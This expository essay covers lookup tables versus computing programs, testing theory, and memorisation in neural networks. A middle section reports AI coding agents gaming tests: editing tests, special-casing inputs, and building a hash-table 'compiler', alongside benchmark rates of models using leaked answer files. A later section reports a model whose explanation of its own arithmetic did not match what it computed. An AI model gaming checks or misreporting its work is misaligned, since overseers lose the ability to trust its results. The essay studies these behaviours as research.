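The memory needed to record which inputs are listed depends on the share of unlisted inputs that the program may wrongly accept, usually written ε. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh reproduce a proof, which goes back to Carter and colleagues in 1978, that the record needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per listed input if the possible inputs far outnumber the listed ones. The proof counts the states the memory can be in, each of which makes the program accept a certain set of inputs. If ε is 1%, this set contains about a hundredth of all possible inputs,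 so a random list of n inputs lies entirely inside it with a probability of about 1 in 100ⁿ. The memory must have a suitable state for every possible list, so it needs at least about 100ⁿ states. That many states require n × log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.64 bits per listed input.

Fingerprints come close to this minimum. The builder computes a seven-bit number, the fingerprint, from each name on the list and stores it with the answer. When asked about a name, the program computes its fingerprint and returns an error if it does not match the stored one. An unlisted name matches by chance one time in 128. The Bloom filter, introduced in 1970, uses about 1.44 times the minimum. It computes several positions in a row of bits from each listed name and sets those bits to 1, then accepts a name only if all its bits are 1. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per listed name.

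A store that never accepts an unlisted name needs much more space. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) gives the minimum size of a full dictionary, which has to identify the stored set exactly. The three kinds of store compare as follows for 10,000 ten-letter names chosen from the 26¹⁰ possible strings.

| Response to an unlisted string | Bits per name | Total |
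|---|---|---|
| Always "girl" or "boy" | 1 | 10,000 |
| An error in 99% of cases | 7.6 | 76,000 |
| Always an error | 36.2 | 362,000 |

A table that reports missing rows is thus longer than one that returns an answer for any input. A tester who knows only a program's length can rule out the first kind more easily than the second, which fails silently and can fit in a much shorter program.

The extra length is needed because the list has no pattern. An adder that rejects "12 + cat" needs only a rule that numbers consist of digits, and that rule stays the same length however many numbers the adder can handle. A short program can therefore recognise invalid inputs, but it can't recognise which of many arbitrary inputs it has seen before.

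Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derive the same minimum from a more general theorem and apply it to language models that have to remember facts without a pattern, such as telephone numbers. In their setting, a model scores every claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a known fact, and confident mistakes are heavily penalized. They proved that the best use of limited memory is to give the same high score to all the facts and a share q of the false claims, and zero to the remaining false claims, rather than give doubtful claims a middling score. No threshold on the score can then separate the facts from the false claims that score equally high. The memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so a model with two bits per fact would accept a quarter of all false claims.

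Guo and Li tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. A visible share of the unfamiliar strings did score as high as the familiar ones, and the networks used about 12% more information than the minimum for their error rates. They also trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 made-up identity numbers or real book numbers, and it came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Its earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

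### Fresh tests

A tester who can draw new inputs at random may not need to know the program's length. If there are billions of possible inputs, a table of 502 rows fails almost every fresh test. A table that covers half of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. Only nearly complete tables are hard to detect. If a table covers 99% of the inputs and returns an error for the rest, it passes 300 fresh tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

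Statisticians reverse this calculation to get the rule of three. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n when n is large. So 300 successes put the failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. The rule covers any kind of fault, however the system works internally. But it holds only for inputs like those the tester drew, and only if nobody built or adjusted the system to fit the tests.

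If the builder has seen the tests, the length of the program becomes important again. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth dealt with this case in *Occam's Razor* (1987). A particular program that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs matches m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the builder could have chosen any of H programs, the probability that at least one such bad program matches all the examples is below H(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

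m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 10,000 bits, so ln H is about 6,932. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, m is about 693,500 examples. The 502 pairs that excluded Harwood's table are far too few to guarantee anything about other inputs. With 693,500, even a program that its builder fitted to the examples must be right on nearly all inputs of the same kind, because so short a program can't have memorised so many arbitrary answers. The same argument rules out the store of names, which Harwood's bound doesn't exclude, because the store needs at least one bit for every answer.

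The guarantee does not cover any particular input. The remaining 1% may all be unusual inputs, such as very long numbers, and a user who sends mostly those may get mostly errors.

For some functions, a tester can do better by using a known property of the function. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993), Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld describe a test for linear functions, such as multiplication by 7. Suppose a box works with twenty-digit numbers and keeps only the last twenty digits of any result. The tester picks two numbers x and y at random and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), without needing to know any right answers. If the box differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, each trial has at least a 0.5% chance of detecting this, so the box has at most about a 5% chance of passing 600 trials. A box that always returns 0 would also pass,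 because that is a linear function too, so the tester has to check separately that the box multiplies by 7.

The same property lets the user correct wrong answers. To multiply a particular x by 7, the user picks a random number r, queries the box at x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input is random on its own, so if the box is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The user repeats this several times and takes the most common result. This works even if x is an input the box always gets wrong. The user could recover a few missing rows of a table this way, but only because they know that the function is linear.

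### Moore's machines

Edward F. Moore had studied a related problem in 1956, but he assumed something different was known about the box. His machines have a fixed number of internal states, and the current state and the next input determine the next state. For example, a machine that adds two numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time, needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry".

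*Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey* (Chang, 1963) lists Moore's result that if any input sequence distinguishes two machines with n states each, a sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs does. The outputs of Moore's machines depended only on the state, but the limit also holds for the adder, whose output depends on the digits as well. For n = 2 the limit is three inputs. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, so there are 100³ = 1,000,000 sequences of three pairs, one for each sum of two numbers from 0 to 999. If a tester knows that a box has at most two states, can reset it before each sum, and finds the last three digits right in all million cases, the box must add numbers of any length correctly. A table with a separate branch for every sum would need 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 states to read the digits, so knowing that the box has at most two states rules out such a table before any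 testing.

This conclusion is far stronger than the others because it covers every untried input. It does not contradict the proof by Papazov and colleagues that no algorithm can find a sufficient test length for every pair of programs. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which arises only for programs whose working memory can grow without limit. Knowing that a program is 10,000 bits long does not limit the memory it uses while it runs.

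This conclusion does not hold if the number of states is unknown. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes Moore's remark that no experiments can identify "a completely unknown machine". Observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* credits E. Mark Gold with showing in 1972 that a learner who knows the number of states and can reset the machine can identify it in a finite time.

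That time can be very long. Moore gave the example of a combination lock, a machine that does nothing unusual until it receives one particular sequence. An adder with a few extra states could work perfectly until it received one particular sequence of six digit pairs, and then go wrong. There are 100⁶, or a trillion, such sequences, so random tests would almost never find the fault.

Engineers who check machines against a specification face the same difficulty. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests in the classic method grows with the number of possible inputs raised to the power e + 1, where e is the number of additional states the machine might have. For the adder, each additional state multiplies the number of tests by 100. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024)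 write that testers rarely have a good reason to assume few additional states, since one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double its states. They propose assuming instead that every state lies within a few steps of one the tester already knows how to reach. They proved that two established methods find every fault under this assumption, which allows many more states but still excludes a combination lock with a long combination.

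### The agent structure problem

Harwood wrote about tables because they kept coming up in work on the agent structure problem, the question of when a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, calls behaviour agent-like if it steers the world towards some outcome in many different environments. His working idea of the corresponding structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of which results the system prefers. His motive is AI safety. If good performance implied this structure, people could infer how a system might act in situations where nobody had yet observed it.

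A lookup table could match any system that performs well over a limited time, even though the table has no model, planner or preferences inside. It would be a version of Block's table, with observations in place of a judge's remarks and actions in place of replies.

Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables. One is to consider only systems whose description is below a certain length. Even if each observation is a single bit, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 observations, so the table soon exceeds any reasonable limit. Storing only the actions, at one bit each, would still take 2¹⁰⁰ bits. But the limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude the agents as well, and nobody knows how short an agent can be. The other way is to add environments until some produce observations for which the table has no row. An agent might handle these, since its model and planner don't depend on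 having encountered the situation before.

Harwood describes his bound as a very weak example of the kind of result Altair is looking for, one that draws a conclusion about a program's structure from a limit on its length and its observed behaviour. Some commenters doubted that the conclusion mattered much. One argued that nearly all real programs mix calculation with tables, and that which algorithm a program uses matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood replied that people and language models can receive far more inputs than they could store, so a table that imitated one of them would have to give a different output for some input.

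Many systems that are not tables are also not agents. Altair's example is a set of mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. The rule is very short and works in new mazes, but it uses no model of the maze and no plan.

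## Programs written to pass their tests

Lookup tables also appear in ordinary software work. Programmers check a function by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. Anyone who can see those tests can write a function that stores the answers instead of computing them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a work on training AI coding agents, calls this visible-test overfitting. It is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task.

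Suppose a programmer has to write a function that recognises leap years and can see three tests, which check that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and that 2023 is not. Both of these functions pass.

```python
def is_leap_stored(year):
    if year == 2000: return True
    if year == 2023: return False
    if year == 2024: return True
    return False

def is_leap_computed(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
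```

The first function stores the three answers and returns False for every other year. The second applies the calendar's rule that a leap year must be divisible by 4, and also by 400 if it ends a century. (The sign % gives the remainder of a division.) The held-out input 2028 separates the two functions, since only the second returns True. Still, the first is right for about 76% of years, because 303 years in every 400 are not leap years. Its mistakes are silent failures, because it returns a wrong answer instead of raising an error. If its last line raised an error, it would be right for only three years, but its failures would be obvious.

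A third function might check only whether the year is divisible by 4. It also passes the visible tests, but it is a real attempt at the rule and is wrong for only three years in every 400, such as 2100. The table of stored answers gives the right result for 2100 only because its default is False. A tester who used 2100 as the only held-out input would therefore reject the nearly correct rule and accept the table.

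### Repairs by deletion

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem around 2015. Their systems repeatedly altered a faulty program until it passed a supplied set of tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published repairs of three such systems. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but it had produced correct patches for only two. Most of the patches amounted to deleting part of the program. If a feature crashes and no test requires it to work, removing it is enough to pass. The researchers then built a system that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as any of the three. In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second set of tests, hidden from the repair systems, to measure what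 they called overfitting.

AI models that write code brought the problem back. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, has 164 short programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool named EvalPlus to raise the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and a program then made more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran a correct solution on every input to get the expected outputs. On the larger test set, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%.

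These drops are not evidence of hard-coded answers. In one example, ChatGPT had to write code that returned the elements common to two lists in sorted order. Its code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a collection that does not keep its order. The order happened to come out right on the original tests. Like the rule that checks only for divisibility by 4, this was real code with a fault that few inputs exposed.

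The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A selection of about 16 tests per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as low as the full set did. Tests chosen only to exercise every branch of the correct solution left it at 86.0%.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A program that stores the answers and one that computes them get the same score on a normal benchmark. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed tasks where passing shows that a program took a shortcut. They had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard problems that each ask for a single function, and for 349 repairs to large existing programs, so that the tests contradicted the written descriptions. For the repairs, they discarded any altered test that the original correct solution still passed.

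Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. For example, a correct function counts two suitable numbers between 10 and 20, but the test requires three. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different outputs for the same input. The model's instructions are to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts it. No program can satisfy both the description and the tests, so the task resembles an invalid input, and the right response is an explicit error.

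GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off single functions. More capable models generally passed more often, although the newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Only some of these passes came from stored answers. In others, the models edited the tests, changed what counts as equal, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. On the one-off repairs, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tested inputs, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. A plain table of inputs and outputs cannot pass the conflicting version, because it holds only one output for each input. On that version, OpenAI's models used all four methods, each in more than 14% of their passes.

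The rates also depended heavily on the instructions and on what else the models could do. On the conflicting single functions, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones, though o3's was still 33% with the strict ones. For the conflicting repairs, Zhong and colleagues added an option to give up and ask for human help. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many of the shortcuts by OpenAI's models therefore happened because the setup gave them no convenient alternative.

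### Measurements from 2026

The newer figures come from tests with different tasks and different definitions of a shortcut. *Reward Hacking*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for impossible coding problems. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, gives results from CheatBench, in which the Center for AI Safety left a file with the finished answer where the model could find it. The security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing its measurements on December 1, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists several of them by model.

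| Test | Model | Rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Answer file within reach | Grok 4.6 | 81.5% |
| Answer file within reach | OpenAI's Astra | 48.2% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
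| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

None of these rates measures hard-coded answers alone, and a rate from one test is weak evidence of the rate on another. Nobody had forbidden the models to open the answer file, so some of that 48.2% may come from a reasonable reading of the task. Claude Fable 5.1 used the file in 5% of game tasks and in every report or factual-knowledge task. On the impossible coding problems, an explicit ban lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%.

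*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in its tasks, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Training models to reason better through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, made them exploit flaws substantially more often.

### A compiler made of stored answers

The most literal lookup table in this research comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). *SpecBench* gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests of each separate feature, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features in ways the specification required.

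One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it wrote computed a hash of the incoming code, found the matching row and produced a program that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favored versions that scored well on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

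The program's length would not have helped show whether it was a lookup table. The tasks have about 60 visible tests on average. For 60 pairs of strings that all differ, Harwood's minimum length for a table is about 830 bits, far less than 2,900 lines of code. The table was also shorter than the real compiler it replaced.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that each worked alone but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues define the whole gap between the visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, yet they say the agent did not intend this failure. The gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

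That reading may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps here but generally had higher rates on the impossible tasks. A skilled programmer can pass the held-out tests by writing a better program, but the impossible tasks cannot be passed honestly, so skill helps there only in finding a shortcut.

### What the tests catch and what they miss

Held-out tests expose a plain table at once, unless its default happens to be right. They miss faults that they don't trigger. For example, a leap-year rule that checks only for divisibility by 4 would pass a hidden set of years that doesn't include 2100 or another century year not divisible by 400. Test scores also don't show why a program failed. A table and an unfinished program may both score near zero, so someone has to read the code. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models do this, the models flagged 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in single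 functions but only 42% to 65% of those in repairs to large programs. In one case, a model accepted the excuse that a wrong behaviour preserved compatibility with older versions.

Showing the agent more tests does not reliably fix the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

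Property-based testing needs no list of expected answers. Claessen and Hughes made it popular with *QuickCheck* (2000), a tool for Haskell. The tester states a property that correct outputs must have, and the tool generates random inputs to look for one that violates it. For leap years, one property is that any eight consecutive years include at least one leap year. The stored answers fail this test from almost any starting year. The rule that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes, because it finds a leap year every four years.

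A stronger property is that any 400 consecutive years include exactly 97 leap years. The faulty rule gives 100 and the table gives at most two, so both fail. But a function that marks every leap year one year late, such as 2025 instead of 2024, has both properties and is still wrong. The three original tests would catch it, so it is worth keeping some worked examples alongside the properties. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how GenProg, used to repair a sorting program, made it return an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order, which is always true of an empty list.

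A tester can compare each output with that of a trusted solution, as Liu and colleagues did, instead of stating a property. The trusted solution then has to be right, and they found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original solutions. One rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because its code was missing a pair of brackets. Random tests of either kind can also miss rare faults. The rule that is wrong for three years in 400 has about a 47% chance of passing a test on 100 random years.

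Changing a constant in a known test takes less work. In a leap-year test, replacing 2024 with 2028 exposes the stored answers, but replacing 2023 with 2025 does not, because False is also the right answer for 2025. The same method can show whether an AI model has memorised a published solution. The tester could describe an invented calendar with a leap year every five years and see whether the model still writes the usual rule with 4, 100 and 400.

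Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight coding models on 19 sets of tasks. They changed each input slightly, then more at each step, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. StarCoder's sensitivity score reached 0.8 on one set, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most. They note that a sharp drop may mean that the model had memorised the original, or that it never learned what it needed for the altered version.

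### Errors inside and outside the specification

The Gregorian calendar, which introduced the present leap-year rule, had its first full year in 1583. If the specification covers only years from then on, a careful function and a table that reports missing rows both return an error for 1500, as the strict table and the careful adder did for "12 + cat". But only the table returns an error for 2028, which the specification covers.

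Even an error on a valid year doesn't prove that somebody hard-coded the test answers, since a programmer may have added an explicit error for a case they planned to handle later.

A tester needs to know which inputs the specification covers to tell an unfinished case from a proper rejection, and the descriptions in coding benchmarks often omit this. Liu and colleagues added conditions to 83 of the HumanEval tasks, such as requiring a number to be greater than zero, and discarded generated inputs that broke them. Their scores therefore don't measure whether programs reject invalid inputs, which robustness tests check by deliberately sending malformed arguments.

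The difference also appears in the code. The careful function contains the limit of 1583 from the specification, while the table contains only the years in the visible tests.

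## Neural networks that memorise and networks that learn addition

Anyone who reads the two leap-year functions can see which one stores its answers. A trained neural network is harder to read because nobody writes rows or rules into it. It is a long formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights may end up storing the examples, computing the function behind them, or doing some of each. Researchers have tried to find out which, first from the outputs and then from the weights.

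### Why a classifier never returns an error

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of a network that sorts images into "cat" and "not a cat". It reads a 28 × 28 pixel image as a list of 784 numbers and assigns a probability to each label. In the most common design, the network divides the space of all possible lists into regions and applies a simple formula within each. The regions cover the whole space, so the network has a formula for any 784 numbers, whether they come from an image of a cat, a bus or television static.

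A network that classifies images using ten labels usually computes a score for each label, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. At least one label therefore gets 10% or more, whatever the image shows. Like the store that returns "girl" or "boy" for any string, the network cannot report an error unless the designer adds a check, such as a rule that rejects an image if no label reaches 90%. That rule works only if the highest percentage is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

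### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made networks memorise by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, ships and horses, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. With random labels, one frog might be labelled a "ship" and the next a "horse". No rule connects these labels with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

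One network with 1.65 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels but labelled only 9.8% of the test images correctly, about as many as guessing would. The same design trained on the true labels also fitted all of them, and it got 86% of the test images right. Training on random labels needed no change of settings and only a little more time. Networks could also memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

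A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence of generalisation. Harwood's argument from length cannot rule out memorising either, because the network is far larger than the labels it would have to store. Specifying one of ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The network's 1.65 million 32-bit weights take up about 53 million bits.

### Twenty copies of each network

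In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) asked what memorising networks do with inputs they have not seen. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, 20 with random labels, and 20 on random pixels in place of the photographs. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers measured confidence and disagreement separately. For disagreement they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

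JSD = H(p̄) − (1/20) Σ H(pₘ),

where pₘ is the list of probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of the 20 lists, and the entropy H measures how evenly a list spreads its probability. Suppose there are only two networks, one certain of "frog" and the other certain of "ship". Their average is half and half, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each list alone has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both networks gave each label 50%, the average would be the same but the divergence would be 0. The measure thus picks up contradiction and ignores shared doubt.

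Networks trained with true labels showed little disagreement throughout training, on both training and test images. Those trained with random labels diverged for a while, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, their accuracy stayed near chance, but they grew more confident and contradicted one another more as training went on. The difference between training and unseen images was even larger for the 20 networks trained on random pixels. On unseen images, they ended up disagreeing about as much as if each had picked its top label at random, somewhat more than the random-label networks did.

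A rule that rejects images with a low top probability would miss many of these silent failures, because the networks give their top answers high probabilities. A tester can find them without knowing the right answers by comparing the outputs of separately trained copies. Attri and Guth trace the idea to a 2004 proposal by Madani, Pennock and Flake, and cite a 2022 finding by Jiang and colleagues that disagreement between separately trained networks closely follows their error rate on new data. Random labels determine a memorising network's output on the training images, but its output on other images depends on its initial weights. If the data contain a pattern, training can find it from many different initial weights.

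The test also shows that the memorising networks don't all return the label of the closest training image by a shared measure of closeness. If they did, they would agree on unseen images, just as twenty copies of the nearest-row table would all answer "1000 + 1" with 1000. Each network could still be returning the label of the closest image by its own measure.

Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all give the same wrong answer. The nearest-row tables always agree and are always wrong, and 20 networks trained to sort dogs from cats may all call a horse a dog. The tester also needs to train the copies, which is rarely possible with somebody else's finished product.

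### How often a network has to see an image

The same researchers counted how many times a network had to see each image before it fitted 95% of its training set. They used nested sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and found that the count for a set of n images roughly followed

t(n) = a + b/n.

With the number of images per update fixed, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while the value of a differed. The table below uses b = 75,000.

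| Training data | a | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 presentations | 12 presentations |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 presentations | 36 presentations |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 presentations | 31 presentations |

The count should fall like this with true labels, because each new frog helps the network recognise the others. If the network stores each randomly labelled pair independently, the count should not fall, because adding rows to a table doesn't make the existing rows easier to store. It would rise if the pairs competed for space. Photographs share edges and textures, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks learn properties of the images even from random labels, which can help when they later train on new images. But the count also fell for random pixels, which have no such common structure.

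The formula also allows a more modest explanation, that the networks may need a start-up period of about 700 updates before they memorise much, and then about 35 presentations of each randomly labelled image. Each update used 108 images, so showing each of n images b/n times takes about 700 updates, whatever n is. This would still be unlike a table, whose first row is no harder to store than its thousandth, but it wouldn't mean that memorising one image helps the networks memorise others.

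The result for random pixels is also fragile. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the size of the training set, the advantage disappeared at the larger sizes. Networks trained on 12,500 or more random-pixel images also did not memorise them all within 100 passes. They ran each combination of settings only once.

### A network that changed methods

A network can also memorise answers at first and later learn to compute them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use its digits as clues.

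Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this late improvement grokking. Grokking did not happen for every operation. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a network that adds modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers, or 30%, which left about 8,940 valid inputs it had not seen. It had symbols only for 0 to 112 and the equals sign, so nobody could give it an invalid input like "12 + cat".

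The network turned addition into rotation by giving each number an angle on a circle, adding the two angles and finding the number at the resulting angle. It did this on five circles at once, on which a step of 1 is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. On the first circle, 100 lies at 100 × 14/113 turns, which is 44/113 of a turn, or about 140°, after leaving out the whole turns. The number 50 lies at 22/113, or about 70°. The two angles add up to 66/113, or about 210°, which is where 37 lies.

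The weights don't add angles directly. They represent each number by the sine and cosine of its angles and combine these with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c gets a score on each circle, equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1 on every circle, which is the maximum. But on the first circle 45 is only 1/113 of a turn from 37 and scores 0.998, so that circle alone barely separates the two. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

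### Evidence from the weights

High accuracy on the held-out sums does not show how the network works them out, so Nanda and colleagues looked inside.

The part of the network that represents the input numbers had significant strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts used five of these. When the researchers removed any of the five from the output, the errors grew sharply. When they kept only these five, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

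They then followed these five frequencies back through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its error on unseen sums stayed high, but removing the frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums, because it was already shifting from memory to trigonometry on those sums. The error on unseen sums then dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised answers.

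A held-out test at pass 9,000 would therefore have suggested that the network had only memorised, although the general method was largely in place. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues also used the idea of two competing methods to predict "ungrokking", and confirmed in experiments that a network that has learned the rule can go back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

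*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the starting weights determine which one wins. Two networks with different starting weights could therefore end up using different frequencies and still give the same answer to every sum.

### Memorised exceptions to a learned rule

A network can also learn addition first and memorise later. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 instead of 7564. By step 4,000, a model gave the right answer for almost all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those right answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from its training data.

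The model still computed the true sum, then replaced it with the memorised answer. The researchers tried to read the first digit of the answer from an intermediate layer. For the corrupted examples, they found the first digit of the true sum about 50% of the time and that of the memorised answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, they found the true digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100% of the time. One neuron normally became active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but after memorisation its activity for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

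Du and colleagues concluded that the model spreads each memorised exception over several inputs and intermediate results, which differs from adding a table of exceptions to a program. If the model had used the input digits as a key to look up each exception, disabling the parts that pass on those digits should have made the lookup fail. When they disabled those parts, the memories weakened only moderately.

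### Three accounts of addition in language models

Large language models learn to add along with everything else in their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable network that approximates the model's internal activity, used it to find the likely steps in the calculation, and checked those steps by altering the model itself.

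Researchers traced how a language model adds 36 and 59 and found two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favours answers that end in 5. Combined, they give 95. The second path relies on a stored digit sum. The IBM 1620 kept the same entry, a 5 marked with a carry, at memory positions 369 and 396. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match the paths they had traced.

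The same entry is active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its volume numbers count the years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which would not have happened if the model had memorised the date. The entry was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. So the model stores digit sums but can use them in text it has not memorised. These examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

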